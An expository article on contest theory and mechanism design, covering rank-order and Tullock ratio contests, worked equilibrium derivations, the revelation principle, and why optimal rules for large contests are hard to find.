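# Why large contests are hard to solve, and how mechanism design finds their best rules

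## Contests, equilibrium and the designer's problem

In economics, a contest is a game in which people compete for prizes by spending effort or money that they cannot recover, whether they win or lose. For example, a rejected college applicant cannot recover years of preparation, and a scientist whose grant proposal fails cannot recover the weeks spent writing it. Contest theory studies how much effort people spend, who wins, and which rules best serve the organiser. The question about rules belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for people who have their own aims and private information.

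Real contests can be very large. *Effort-Maximizing Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) gives examples from the United States. In 2012, four-year colleges received more than 8 million applications and enrolled about 1.5 million first-year students. The National Science Foundation was receiving more than 40,000 research grant applications a year and making more than 10,000 awards. The network equipment company Cisco had more than 15,000 American partner firms and held several sales competitions among them. Contestants in such large contests differ in talent, money and how much they want to win. The prizes often differ too, as places at different colleges are not worth the same.

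*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, lists what a model of a contest needs: a set of contestants, the efforts they can choose, a prize, the cost of each effort, and a rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. Models differ mostly in that rule.

### Two rules for deciding who wins

In a rank-order contest the highest effort takes the largest prize, the second-highest effort takes the second-largest, and so on, with a fair lottery to break ties. Economists also call it an all-pay contest or all-pay auction, because it resembles an auction in which the losers pay their bids too. In the version that Olszewski and Siegel use, a contestant who exerts effort x and receives prize y has the payoff

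v·h(y) − c(x),

where h(y) is the worth of the prize on a common scale, c(x) is the cost of the effort, and v is the contestant's type. A type is a number that describes how much a contestant values a prize, or how able they are. The two readings are interchangeable in this model: dividing the payoff by v gives h(y) − c(x)/v, in which a higher type finds effort cheaper, and the division changes nobody's best choice.

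In a ratio contest, more effort raises a contestant's chance of winning, but the contestant who makes the most effort can still lose. Each contestant's chance of winning is their effective effort divided by the total for all contestants. Effective effort is usually a·xʳ, where x is effort and a is the contestant's productivity. If the exponent r is below 1, each extra unit of effort adds less effective effort than the one before, and if r is above 1, it adds more. If nobody makes any effort, all have the same chance. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this form in 1980, and many papers call it the Tullock contest. With r = 1 and equal productivity, it is a simple lottery in which each unit of effort works like a ticket.

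Suppose two equally productive contestants exert efforts of 30 and 10. A rank-order contest always gives the prize to the first contestant. The lottery gives that contestant a 75% chance of winning, and a ratio contest with r = 2 gives a 90% chance. As r grows without limit, the chance approaches 100%, so a rank-order contest with a single prize is the limiting case of a ratio contest.

Stergios Skaperdas gave a theoretical argument for the ratio form in 1996, when he proved that it follows from a handful of conditions. Two of them are that a contestant's chance of winning rises with their own effort and falls with a rival's, and that removing one contestant leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes such principles as basic and widely accepted. Corchón finds the condition about removing a contestant debatable,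 and gives a counterexample from a sports league of three teams. Team 1 does better than Team 2 in their two matches, but it finishes first only if it also beats Team 3, which happens half the time. Otherwise Team 2 finishes first. Without Team 3, Team 1 is certain to win, so its chance relative to Team 2's changes even though no team's effort does. The ratio form is therefore a convenient assumption that suits some contests better than others.

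### Information and equilibrium

Under complete information, every contestant knows every other contestant's type. *Large Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2013) offers a weaker interpretation, more plausible for a field of thousands, in which contestants know the make-up of the field, as applicants may when a college releases data about its applicant pool. Under incomplete information, each contestant knows their own type but only the probability distribution from which each rival's type is drawn.

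The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, which is a list of efforts, one for each contestant, such that nobody can gain by changing only their own. When types are private, a contestant's strategy is a plan that gives an effort for each type they might have. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of these plans, one for each contestant, in which every type of every contestant does as well as possible on average, given the others' plans.

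A strategy is pure if it fixes the effort and mixed if the contestant chooses effort at random from a given distribution. Mixed strategies are normal in rank-order contests under complete information. When two equal rivals compete for one prize, for example, no pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium. If their efforts differ, the one ahead could still win with less effort, just above the other's. If their efforts are equal, either can win outright with slightly more or, if the prize isn't worth that much effort, do better by giving up. The rivals must therefore choose their efforts at random. Pure strategies can be an equilibrium when types are private. Olszewski and Siegel point out that incomplete information leads to fixed efforts that rise with type, provided that strict single crossing holds: if a larger prize is at least worth the extra effort to a lower type, every higher type strictly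 prefers making that effort for the larger prize.

In a small example of such an equilibrium, two people compete for one prize in a rank-order contest. Each unit of effort lowers a contestant's payoff by one unit, and each person's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a contestant with value v exerts effort v²/2. If the rival follows this rule, an effort of z²/2 wins whenever the rival's value is below z, which happens with probability z. The contestant's expected payoff is therefore v·z − z²/2, which is largest at z = v, where effort is v²/2. For example, someone with a value of 0.8 exerts effort 0.32 and wins four times in five.

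### What a solved contest looks like

The simple lottery with identical contestants has a solution short enough to derive in full. Let n contestants compete for a prize worth v to each of them, and let X be the total effort of one contestant's rivals. If that contestant spends x, the expected payoff is

v·x/(x + X) − x.

At the best choice, one more unit of spending brings in exactly what it costs:

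v·X/(x + X)² = 1.

Identical contestants who behave alike have X = (n − 1)x, and substituting this gives

x = (n − 1)v/n².

With two contestants and a prize of 100, each spends 25. Each wins half the time, so the expected payoff is 50 − 25 = 25. With ten contestants, each spends 9, for a total of 90, and the expected payoff is 10 − 9 = 1.

No other equilibrium exists. Everyone who takes part faces the same total effort, so the condition for a best choice holds only if they all exert the same effort, and anyone staying out would gain by joining in. If everyone stayed out, any one of them could win the whole prize with the smallest effort. Corchón gives the formula for a somewhat wider class of contests, with a common exponent r of at most 1 and a cost of c per unit of effort, in which each contestant exerts r(n − 1)v/(n²c). The total cost of effort is r(n − 1)v/n, which approaches rv as n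 grows, so in a large lottery, where r = 1, it is nearly the full value of the prize.

A formula like this, which gives equilibrium behaviour explicitly in terms of the contest's parameters, is called a closed form. It lets an organiser compare rules with simple arithmetic, without running the contests. Suppose an organiser has 100 to award among four identical contestants and wants as much total effort as possible. A single lottery for the whole sum yields a total effort of 75. Two separate lotteries for 50, with two contestants in each, yield 25 each, or 50 in total, so the single lottery is better.

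### The designer's problem

That comparison is a miniature of contest design in general. Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, sets out the usual order of events. The designer announces how prizes will depend on efforts. The contestants, who know the rules and their own types, choose their efforts at the same time. The designer then awards the prizes as promised. Since the contestants respond to the rules, the designer has to anticipate the response before choosing. If R stands for a set of rules, x*(R) for the equilibrium efforts under those rules, and W for whatever the designer cares about, the problem is to

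choose R to maximise W(x*(R)),

subject to limits such as a fixed prize budget.

The right W depends on the contest. A sales manager may want the largest total effort, and the sponsor of a research prize may care only about the best entry. Sometimes effort is pure waste, as in fights over monopoly rights. Corchón observes that a planner concerned with social welfare would stop many such contests but might subsidise a research contest.

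The standard method works backwards. It first solves the contestants' stage for every set of rules R the designer might announce, which gives x*(R), and then finds the best R. Solving one contest is not enough, because the designer must know how behaviour would shift with each change in the rules. Olszewski and Siegel describe the central challenge of contest design as optimising over all feasible contests when even one of them may be difficult or impossible to solve.

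### Three meanings of "intractable"

Papers on contests use "intractable" for three different obstacles, and a method that overcomes one may not help with another.

Ewerhart (2024), in *Solving the n-player Tullock contest*, proves that equilibrium efforts, winning chances and payoffs in the ratio contest cannot in general be written using only basic arithmetic and roots. The proof uses Galois theory, the algebra behind the classical result that equations of the fifth degree have no general solution in roots. Formulas do exist when contestants have equal valuations, when returns to effort are constant, or when there are only two contestants. Ewerhart and colleagues stress that the equilibrium can still be found numerically when there is no formula, and they compute it quickly to any precision when every exponent is at most 1.

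Another obstacle is the lack of a fast algorithm. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. He et al. show that when many contestants in a ratio contest have exponents between 1 and 2, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for this problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem whose proposed answers can be checked quickly. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022), in *Simultaneous Contests with Equal Sharing Allocation of Prizes*, found a similar barrier when several contests run at once and each splits its prize equally among all who meet its criterion. A pure equilibrium always exists in that setting, but finding one is PLS-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems of finding a solution that no small change can improve. Both results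 concern the worst case, so a particular contest may still be easy to solve, and both papers also offer methods for finding approximate equilibria.

The obstacle that matters most to a designer is that an algorithm may solve any given contest and still be of little use for choosing among contests. Olszewski and Siegel, surveying rank-order contests under complete information, found closed forms only for narrow cases, such as two contestants and one prize, and algorithms for some others. They add that algorithmic solutions make further analysis "difficult or impossible", including basic questions such as how behaviour changes when a prize grows. Trying every possibility is a poor substitute. A designer who divides a budget into whole percentage points among prizes for a hundred contestants has 190,569,292 divisions to test, and the best one for that population of contestants would not show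 how to divide the budget for another.

Economists may be unable to find a contest's best rules even when they know its equilibrium. In 2001, Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela studied contestants who are alike except for their private types. They showed that several prizes may draw out more effort than one if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, but they did not characterise the best division of the prize budget. According to Zhang, economists came to consider that problem generally intractable. Zhang has since solved it for contestants of this kind.

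### The revelation principle

Mechanism design can optimise a contest without a formula for its equilibrium. It replaces the contest with a direct mechanism, in which contestants report their types and the designer uses the reports to assign each of them an effort and a chance of a prize. Nobody needs to run this mechanism in practice. It is useful mathematically because two simple conditions describe which direct mechanisms can work.

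Consider one contestant and suppose the others report truthfully. Let Q(z) be the contestant's chance of the prize after reporting type z, averaged over what the rivals' types might be, and let C(z) be the average cost of the effort that the designer then requires. Economists call Q the interim allocation, because it describes the contestant's prospects at the moment when they know only their own type. The mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is a best choice for every type:

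v·Q(v) − C(v) ≥ v·Q(z) − C(z) for every true type v and every report z.

It is individually rational if no type does worse than by staying out:

v·Q(v) − C(v) ≥ 0 for every v.

The earlier example with two private values fits this form. Both people report their values, anyone who reports z must exert effort z²/2, and the higher report wins the prize. Then Q(z) = z and C(z) = z²/2. A person with value v who reports z gets a payoff of v·z − z²/2, which is largest when z = v. Reporting truthfully therefore earns v²/2, which is never negative.

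The revelation principle is the statement that this translation always succeeds: for any equilibrium of any game, some incentive compatible direct mechanism produces the same outcome. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proves it for auctions in a few lines, and the argument carries over to contests:

1. Take any contest and any equilibrium of it, and let s(v) be the effort that a contestant of type v exerts in that equilibrium. Each contestant may have a different plan s.
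2. Build a direct mechanism in which the designer collects reports, requires the effort s(z) from a contestant who reports z, and awards prizes as the original rules would for those efforts. If the equilibrium is mixed, the designer draws the effort from the same distribution that the contestant would have used.
3. If everyone reports truthfully, efforts and prizes are the same as in the original equilibrium.
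4. Suppose a contestant of type v could gain by reporting z. The same contestant could then have gained in the original contest by exerting s(z) in place of s(v). But s(v) was a best choice there, so no such gain exists.

A contestant who profits from lying to the designer could already have profited in the original game by "lying to himself", in Myerson's phrase. Individual rationality also carries over. A contestant could always spend nothing in the original contest, so the equilibrium payoff cannot be below zero.

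Every equilibrium of every possible contest corresponds to a direct mechanism that satisfies the two conditions, so the designer can search those mechanisms for the best outcome without solving a single contest. No contest can do better than that outcome, and any contest with an equilibrium that achieves it is optimal. Incentive compatibility makes the search easier because it ties each type's payoff to its chances of winning. The designer can therefore score every prize by a "virtual value", which is the type's value for the prize minus the rent that higher types gain from it. The search is simpler still for very large rank-order contests, because a mechanism for one agent approximates their equilibrium outcomes, as the published version of *Large Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) showed.

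The principle has limits. A designer who must use a particular kind of contest, say one that rewards rank alone, may find that no contest of that kind corresponds to the best direct mechanism. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, identifies multiple equilibria as another problem the principle does not address. Rules that produce the best outcome in one equilibrium may have another equilibrium with a worse outcome, and the contestants might play that one.

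## Why contests decided by rank resist solution

When two people with known values compete for one prize, two short formulas describe the equilibrium of a rank-order contest. Large contests have more contestants and prizes, the prizes differ in worth, and information is often private. Each of these makes the equilibrium harder to find or use.

### Two contestants and one prize

Suppose two contestants value the prize at v₁ and v₂, with v₁ > v₂, and each unit of effort lowers a contestant's payoff by one unit. No pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium, for the same reasons as when both value the prize equally.

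The contestants must therefore randomise. All the effort levels a contestant uses in a mixed strategy must give the same expected payoff, because otherwise the contestant would drop the worse ones. This condition is enough to derive the equilibrium. Let G₁(x) and G₂(x) be the probabilities that contestants 1 and 2 exert effort of at most x.

1. Both contestants have the same maximum effort, since nobody gains by exceeding the rival's maximum. It cannot be above v₂, because contestant 2 would lose by spending more than the prize is worth.
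2. It cannot be below v₂ either. If it were, both contestants would earn a positive payoff at the top of the range. But at the bottom of the range at least one of them almost never wins, and so earns nothing.
3. At the maximum effort v₂ a contestant wins for certain. This gives contestant 1 a payoff of v₁ − v₂ and contestant 2 a payoff of zero. The other efforts in use must give the same payoffs, so v₁·G₂(x) − x = v₁ − v₂ and v₂·G₁(x) − x = 0.
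4. Solving these equations gives G₁(x) = x/v₂ and G₂(x) = (v₁ − v₂ + x)/v₁ for efforts from 0 to v₂.

*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) credits this solution to Hillman and Riley. Suppose the two contestants value the prize at 1 and 1/2. The stronger contestant is equally likely to exert any effort between 0 and 1/2, so their average effort is 1/4. The weaker one exerts no effort half the time and otherwise randomises in the same way, so their average effort is 1/8 overall. The stronger contestant wins three times in four and has an expected payoff of 1/2.

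If the stronger contestant's value doubles to 2, that contestant's effort stays the same, because G₁ depends only on v₂. The weaker contestant now exerts no effort three times in four, and average total effort falls from 3/8 to 5/16. An organiser who wants effort would therefore prefer evenly matched contestants.

### More contestants, and too many equilibria

A third contestant with a value v₃ below v₂ stays out, so the equilibrium does not change. To win, this contestant would have to beat both of the others, and an effort of x beats contestant 1 with probability x/v₂. The expected winnings are therefore at most v₃·x/v₂, which is less than x. Baye and colleagues report that the equilibrium is unique when v₁ > v₂ > v₃.

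Ties between values are more troublesome because they can allow many equilibria. Suppose three contestants all value the prize at 1. In one equilibrium, all three behave alike, and each exerts effort of at most x with probability √x. In another, the third contestant exerts nothing and the other two play the two-person equilibrium. Baye and colleagues found a continuum of equilibria between these two. For any number b from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which the third contestant exerts either nothing or at least b. If b is 1/4, for example, that contestant exerts nothing half the time and otherwise exerts more than 1/4. The other two compete harder at low efforts, so low efforts would be unprofitable for the third. Earlier authors had missed these equilibria in a list they claimed was complete.

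Total effort averages 1 in all of these equilibria, so an organiser who wants effort need not care which one the contestants play. Baye and colleagues show that total effort does differ between equilibria when one strong contestant faces several equal, weaker ones. It is highest when only one of the weaker contestants competes, and lowest when they all use the same strategy. With values of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, for example, average total effort is 0.375 if one of the weaker contestants stays out and about 0.362 if both compete using the same strategy. The payoffs are 1/2, 0 and 0 in both cases.

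The gap is small here, but it means that the designer's objective W(x*(R)) no longer has a single value for a given set of rules R. Baye and colleagues give the example of several firms that lobby a regulator for a monopoly while a consumer group lobbies against them. The consumer group has more to gain, because a monopoly costs consumers more than it earns for the firm. A corrupt regulator who pockets the lobbying money would prefer the equilibrium in which only one firm lobbies, but cannot make the firms play it. But exact ties in value are rare, and the extra equilibria disappear once the values differ slightly.

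### Several identical prizes

Clark and Riis (1998), in *Competition over More Than One Prize*, studied contests with several identical prizes, such as promotions to the same grade. Suppose there are m prizes, nobody can win more than one, and the contestants' values are v₁ > v₂ > v₃ and so on. Only the first m + 1 contestants compete, and all of them use efforts up to a maximum of v_{m+1}, the value of the weakest contestant who takes part. They differ in the lowest effort they use. For contestant i, with i less than m, the formula is

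lowest effort = v_{m+1} · [1 − (v_{i+1}/v_i)·(v_{i+2}/v_i)···(v_m/v_i)].

The lowest effort is zero for contestants m and m + 1. It is higher for stronger contestants, because all the ratios in the product are smaller for them.

Suppose four contestants with values 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 compete for two prizes. The contestant with value 1/4 stays out. To win a prize, this contestant would have to beat two of the other three, while the contestant with value 1/2 has to beat only one of the two stronger contestants, values the prize twice as much, and still only breaks even. The maximum effort is 1/2, and the formula gives a lowest effort of 1/2 · (1 − 3/4) = 1/8 for the strongest contestant.

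The same number comes out of the equilibrium conditions. With three active contestants and two prizes, a contestant misses out only if both active rivals exert more. Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the chances that the contestants with values 1, 3/4 and 1/2 exert more than x. At the maximum effort of 1/2, a contestant with value v wins for certain and gets v − 1/2. All other efforts in use must give the same payoff, so the chance that both rivals exert more than x must be (1/2 − x)/v. This gives three equations:

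S₂S₃ = 1/2 − x, S₁S₃ = (4/3)(1/2 − x), S₁S₂ = 2(1/2 − x).

Multiplying the last two equations and dividing by the first gives S₁² = (8/3)(1/2 − x). At x = 1/8, S₁ equals 1, so the strongest contestant always exerts more than 1/8. Below 1/8, only the other two contestants compete, and only their two equations apply. An effort just above zero would win the strongest contestant a prize one time in three, for a payoff of about 1/3, which is less than the equilibrium payoff of 1/2.

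| Value | Efforts used | Average effort | Chance of a prize | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 to 1/2 | 0.375 | 87.5% | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 0.297 | 72.9% | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 0 (one time in three), or up to 1/2 | 0.198 | 39.6% | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

This is still a closed form, but a piecewise one. With m prizes and distinct values, the range of efforts splits into m intervals, each with its own set of active contestants and formulas. With thousands of prizes, a sum such as total effort has thousands of pieces, and the boundaries between them move whenever a value or the number of prizes changes.

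### Payoffs without strategies

The payoffs in the table follow a simple pattern, in which each active contestant gets their own value minus 1/2, the value of the weakest active contestant. Siegel (2009), in *All-Pay Contests*, showed that a similar rule holds far more widely. Contestants may have quite different cost functions, and one may find low efforts cheap and high efforts expensive while another finds the reverse. The rule uses three quantities:

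- A contestant's reach is the highest effort that costs no more than the prize is worth to them.
- The threshold is the reach of contestant m + 1, when contestants are in order of reach and there are m identical prizes.
- A contestant's power is the payoff from winning a prize with an effort equal to the threshold.

In every equilibrium, each contestant's expected payoff is their power, or zero if their power is negative. The proof does not require finding an equilibrium. The m contestants with the longest reach can all secure at least their power, because an effort just above the threshold beats everyone outside this group. To show that they get no more, Siegel takes any m + 1 contestants and considers the lowest effort any of them uses. At or near that effort, one of them must have a zero or near-zero chance of winning, and so an expected payoff of zero. So at most m contestants have positive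 payoffs. Each of those m must sometimes exert an effort close to or above the threshold, since otherwise contestant m + 1 could win for certain at a profit. An effort at or above the threshold earns at most a contestant's power, and all efforts used in a mixed strategy earn the same, so none of the m can expect more than their power.

The theorem requires that only contestant m + 1 have a power of exactly zero, and that this contestant's costs be rising at the threshold. Siegel calls these conditions generic because a small change to a contest that violates them is enough to make them hold. Siegel also gives an example where the second condition fails, and the stronger of two contestants has a power near zero but an equilibrium payoff close to the full value of the prize.

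When everyone values a prize at the same sum of money V, the theorem also gives the total cost of effort, which is mV minus the payoffs. For other objectives, the payoffs are not enough. Suppose the organiser changes the rules so that losers pay only a fraction of the cost of their effort, while winners still pay all of it. In the contest with values of 1 and 1/2, the payoffs are 1/2 and 0 whatever the fraction. But as the fraction shrinks toward zero, the stronger contestant's chance of winning rises from 75% toward certainty, and average total spending rises from 3/8 toward 1/2. Siegel also constructs a contest with four contestants that has two equilibria with the same payoffs, in which different people compete and total spending differs.

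### An algorithm for the strategies

To find behaviour as well as payoffs, Siegel (2008), in *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments*, gives an algorithm for contests with m identical prizes and m + 1 contestants. Costs must rise strictly with effort, and each cost function must consist of finitely many smooth pieces of a standard kind, such as polynomials. The algorithm takes the payoffs as known and works upward from zero:

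1. Find how often contestant m + 1 exerts no effort. The payoffs determine this, and nobody else exerts zero effort with positive probability.
2. Work out which contestants are active just above the current effort, meaning that efforts there are among their best choices.
3. Solve the equations that keep the active contestants' payoffs constant, and hold everyone else's distribution fixed.
4. Continue upward until an inactive contestant could do as well by joining in, or until an active contestant's distribution function would have to fall, which is impossible. The set of active contestants changes at that point, and the process returns to step 2.
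5. Stop at the threshold.

The set of active contestants can change several times as effort rises. In Siegel's example with three contestants and two prizes, contestants 2 and 3 compete at the lowest efforts. Contestant 1 then joins and contestant 2 drops out. Contestant 2 returns at a higher effort, contestant 3 drops out over a range of efforts, and all three compete near the threshold. Contestants 2 and 3 therefore each use low and high efforts but none in a range between them. A small change in the costs does not remove these gaps.

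Siegel proves that the resulting equilibrium is the only one. The proof is hard because Siegel cannot assume that an equilibrium divides into intervals. With less regular costs, Siegel constructs an equilibrium in which one contestant's best efforts form a Cantor set, an infinite set of points that contains no interval. Clark and Riis had claimed that their equilibrium was unique, but their proof contained an error. Siegel's results show that the claim was right whenever contestant m + 1's value differs from everyone else's.

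### Unequal prizes

When prizes differ, contestants care about their exact rank as well as whether they win. Bulow and Levin (2005), in *Matching and Price Competition*, studied this problem in the American market for medical residents. In their model, hospitals are the contestants and residents are the prizes. Each hospital offers a salary. The highest offer gets the best resident, the second-highest gets the next best, and so on. A hospital pays its offer whichever resident it gets, so the offer works like effort in a rank-order contest.

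Their simplest example has three contestants with types 1, 2 and 3, and three prizes worth 1, 2 and 3 on a common scale. A contestant's value for a prize is the product of the two numbers. Overtaking one more rival always raises the prize by one step. At any effort a contestant uses, the type multiplied by the rate at which extra effort overtakes rivals must therefore equal 1, the cost of a unit of effort. That rate is the sum of the rivals' probability densities. The solution starts from the highest efforts:

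1. Suppose only types 2 and 3 use the highest efforts. Type 3 is indifferent between them if type 2 has a density of 1/3, and type 2 is indifferent if type 3 has a density of 1/2. Together the densities come to 5/6. Type 1 would gain less than one unit of prize for each unit of effort, and so stays away.
2. With a density of 1/2, type 3 uses up all its probability over a range of length 2. Type 2 uses up only 2/3 of its probability there and has 1/3 left.
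3. Below that range, types 1 and 2 compete. Type 1's indifference requires a density of 1 from type 2, whose remaining probability therefore covers a range of length 1/3. Type 2's indifference requires a density of 1/2 from type 1, who uses up 1/6 of its probability on this range.
4. The lowest effort must be zero. Type 1 therefore exerts nothing with probability 5/6 and otherwise exerts up to 1/3. Type 2 uses efforts from 0 to 7/3, and type 3 uses efforts from 1/3 to 7/3.

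Bulow and Levin turn these steps into an algorithm for any number of contestants. In the equilibrium it finds, each contestant randomises over a single interval, and the intervals are staggered, with higher types using higher ranges. Contestants therefore compete only with others close to them in rank. In a contest of this form with 100 contestants, the strongest competes for the best prize only against contestants 87 to 99. The intervals become relatively narrow as the contest grows, which later makes an approximation possible. For a finite contest, however, the algorithm computes the equilibrium step by step and does not give a formula for it.

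The procedure relies on equal steps between prizes. If the step from third to second prize is smaller than the step from second to first, the value of overtaking a rival depends on how many rivals a contestant has already beaten. *Asymmetric all-pay contests with heterogeneous prizes* (Xiao, 2016) solves two families of contests with unequal steps. In one, each prize is a fixed multiple of the next one down. In the other, the steps between prizes grow by a constant amount. Professional tennis comes close to the first pattern. At the 2013 US Open, the winner received $2.6 million, the runner-up $1.3 million and each losing semi-finalist $650,000.

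In Xiao's example, three contestants compete for prizes of 4 and 1, and a unit of effort costs them 4, 6 and 7 respectively. The contestant with the highest cost exerts no effort 57% of the time. Another 32% of the time, this contestant exerts an effort of up to about 0.05, which may be enough to win the small prize. The remaining 11% of the time, the effort is between 0.34 and 0.57, which has a good chance of winning the large prize. Efforts between 0.05 and 0.34 would lose money. For example, an effort of 0.2 costs this contestant 1.4 and brings an expected prize of only about 1.27, because the two stronger contestants compete hard in that range.

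Bulow and Levin's algorithm cannot handle these gaps because it requires single intervals. Siegel's algorithm also fails, since it starts from known payoffs, and the payoff rule does not extend to prizes of different sizes, where contestants may not even have the same maximum effort. Xiao instead starts with the strongest contestants and adds weaker ones one at a time. Each added contestant's payoff is the most they could get against the stronger contestants' equilibrium strategies in the smaller contest, and their strategy follows from that payoff. Xiao also proves that the gaps are nested: where a contestant has a gap, any weaker contestant whose range covers those efforts has one too. This narrows the search for gaps, but the method depends on the particular form of the prizes.

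Even contests with few contestants can be hard to solve. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* (2023) examines contests with two unequal prizes and finds that the most complex case has only three contestants, two of them identical.

### Why these solutions do not settle design

A designer can use these results to evaluate particular contests, and sometimes to prove general claims about them. Xiao, for example, finds that a school gets more total effort by mixing students of different abilities than by separating them if and only if the prizes are unequal enough at the top. Xiao also finds cases in which several prizes draw out more effort than a single large one. An algorithm can therefore support conclusions about design, although Olszewski and Siegel were pessimistic about further analysis.

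However, both of Xiao's conclusions compare contests within the solved families, where prizes follow a geometric or quadratic sequence. Most of the ways a designer could divide a budget fall outside these families, and these methods cannot solve the resulting contests. For example, Olszewski and Siegel noted in 2013 that no one had characterised the equilibrium when the value of prizes rises with the cube of their rank, or with any higher power.

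Even when a family of contests has been solved, finding the best prizes is difficult. The usual method is to work out how total effort responds to a small increase in a prize. In these equilibria, a small increase shifts all the points at which contestants become active or inactive, and a larger one can change the order in which they do so. The algorithm then has to run again for the new contest, and its output gives no formula for the change in effort. Xiao (2018), in *Equilibrium analysis of the all-pay contest with two nonidentical prizes*, later found a closed form for two unequal prizes and three or more contestants with constant marginal costs, but still computed the best division of the prize money numerically.

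### Private information

When types are private, contestants no longer need to randomise their effort, but another difficulty arises if their types have different probability distributions. For example, an organiser may know that one applicant comes from a stronger school, so this applicant's type has a different distribution from the others'.

Take two contestants, one prize and a cost of one per unit of effort. Let φ₁(x) be the type of contestant 1 who exerts x, and let H₁(x) be the chance that contestant 1 exerts less than x. Define φ₂ and H₂ in the same way. At a best choice, one more unit of effort must raise the expected prize by exactly what it costs:

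φ₁(x)·H₂′(x) = 1 and φ₂(x)·H₁′(x) = 1.

If the contestants have the same distribution of types and follow the same plan, the two equations become one. For example, if types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation is φ(x)·φ′(x) = 1, and in its solution a contestant of type v exerts effort v²/2. If the distributions differ, each contestant's plan depends on the other's, so the two differential equations have to be solved together.

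With two contestants there is a shortcut. Let k(v) be the type of contestant 2 who exerts the same effort as type v of contestant 1, and let f₁ and f₂ be the densities of the two type distributions. Dividing one equation by the other removes effort altogether:

k′(v) = k(v)·f₁(v) / (v·f₂(k(v))).

The two contestants' highest types must exert the same effort, since neither contestant gains by exceeding the other's maximum, and the solution can be worked out from that point. Suppose contestant 1's type is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, while contestant 2's type is the higher of two such draws. A contestant 1 of type v then exerts the same effort as a contestant 2 of type k(v) = 1 + ½ ln v. Contestant 1 exerts nothing if their type is below about 0.135, because the competition is too strong. At a type of 0.5, contestant 1 exerts about 0.144, the same as a contestant 2 of type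 0.65, whereas a contestant 2 of type 0.5 exerts only about 0.068. Contestant 1 therefore sometimes beats a rival who values the prize more.

The shortcut breaks down with three contestants. Each now has to beat two others, so the condition for contestant 1 is φ₁·(H₂H₃)′ = 1, and the other two conditions have the same form. Write g₁ for H₁/φ₁, and define g₂ and g₃ similarly. Solving the three equations for the rate at which H₁ grows gives

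H₁′/H₁ = (g₂ + g₃ − g₁) / (2·H₁H₂H₃).

The right-hand side is negative wherever g₁ is larger than g₂ + g₃. H₁ is a cumulative probability and cannot fall as effort rises, so contestant 1 chooses no effort in that range. Solving the equations therefore requires working out which contestants are active at each effort and, at the same time, how they behave. If contestant 1 is active both below and above the range, their effort jumps across it as their type rises.

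The starting point can also be missing. Suppose the highest possible types are 1, 1 and 0.4. At the highest effort, H₁, H₂ and H₃ all equal 1, so the g's are 1, 1 and 2.5. The third contestant therefore cannot be active there, and their maximum effort is another unknown. Siegel observes that most models with private information avoid these complications by assuming that all types come from the same distribution. Parreiras and Rubinchik allowed the distributions to differ, and Siegel describes their result as a partial characterisation of the equilibrium.

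Numerical methods can still solve particular cases. Bulow and Levin considered a version of their hospital model in which each hospital knows its own value for a better resident, but rivals know only the range in which that value lies. The equilibrium strategies are then pure, but finding them means solving sets of non-linear differential equations piece by piece. Michael Grubb used Matlab to compute the equilibrium for Bulow and Levin with several numbers of hospitals. The results were very close to the mixed equilibrium with known values, and almost identical to it when there were many hospitals.

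## Why contests decided by shares of effort resist solution

Contestants in a ratio contest often have no reason to randomise, because no level of effort guarantees a win. The difficulties therefore differ from those of rank-order contests, and depend mainly on whether the exponent r is below, equal to or above 1.

### From many unknowns to one

Suppose contestant i values the prize at v_i and exerts effort x_i, measured in the same units as v_i. Let y_i = x_iʳ be their effective effort, and let Y be the sum of effective efforts across all contestants. Contestant i wins with probability p_i = y_i/Y and has an expected payoff of v_i·p_i − x_i.

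A small increase in x_i raises y_i at the rate r·y_i/x_i, and an increase in y_i raises p_i at the rate (Y − y_i)/Y². At the best choice, the gain from a little more effort equals its cost:

v_i · (r·y_i/x_i) · (Y − y_i)/Y² = 1.

Multiplying both sides by x_i gives

x_i = r·v_i·p_i·(1 − p_i).

Contestants therefore spend the largest fraction of what the prize is worth to them when their chance of winning is 1/2, and very little when they are almost sure to win or lose.

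Effort also equals (p_i·Y)^(1/r), because y_i = p_i·Y. When r is at most 1, these two expressions for effort determine p_i for any given Y. The contest can then be solved by guessing Y, working out each contestant's chance, and adjusting the guess until the chances add up to 1. This leaves Y as the only unknown to search for, even with a thousand contestants.

### The lottery formula

When r = 1, effort is simply p_i·Y, and the condition becomes p_i = 1 − Y/v_i. If k contestants compete, their chances add up to k − Y·Σ(1/v_i), where the sum runs over those k contestants. Setting this equal to 1 gives

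Y = (k − 1)/Σ(1/v_i).

Y is also the total effort here, since effort and effective effort are the same.

If a person's value v_i is below Y, the expression 1 − Y/v_i is negative, so that person stays out. When the others' efforts total Y, a first small unit of effort gives a person a chance of winning of about 1/Y. That chance is worth v_i/Y, which exceeds the one unit of effort only if v_i is above Y.

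We can find who competes by starting with the two highest values and computing Y. If the next value is above Y, we add that contestant and compute Y again. The new total is higher than the old one but still below the newcomer's value, so the newcomer does not regret joining. We stop at the first contestant whose value is not above Y.

Suppose four contestants value the prize at 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The first two alone would exert a total effort of 3/7, or about 0.43. The third, with a value of 1/2, joins and raises the total to 6/13, or about 0.46. The fourth stays out. The three competitors win with probabilities 7/13, 5/13 and 1/13. In a rank-order contest for the same prize, the third contestant would have stayed out too.

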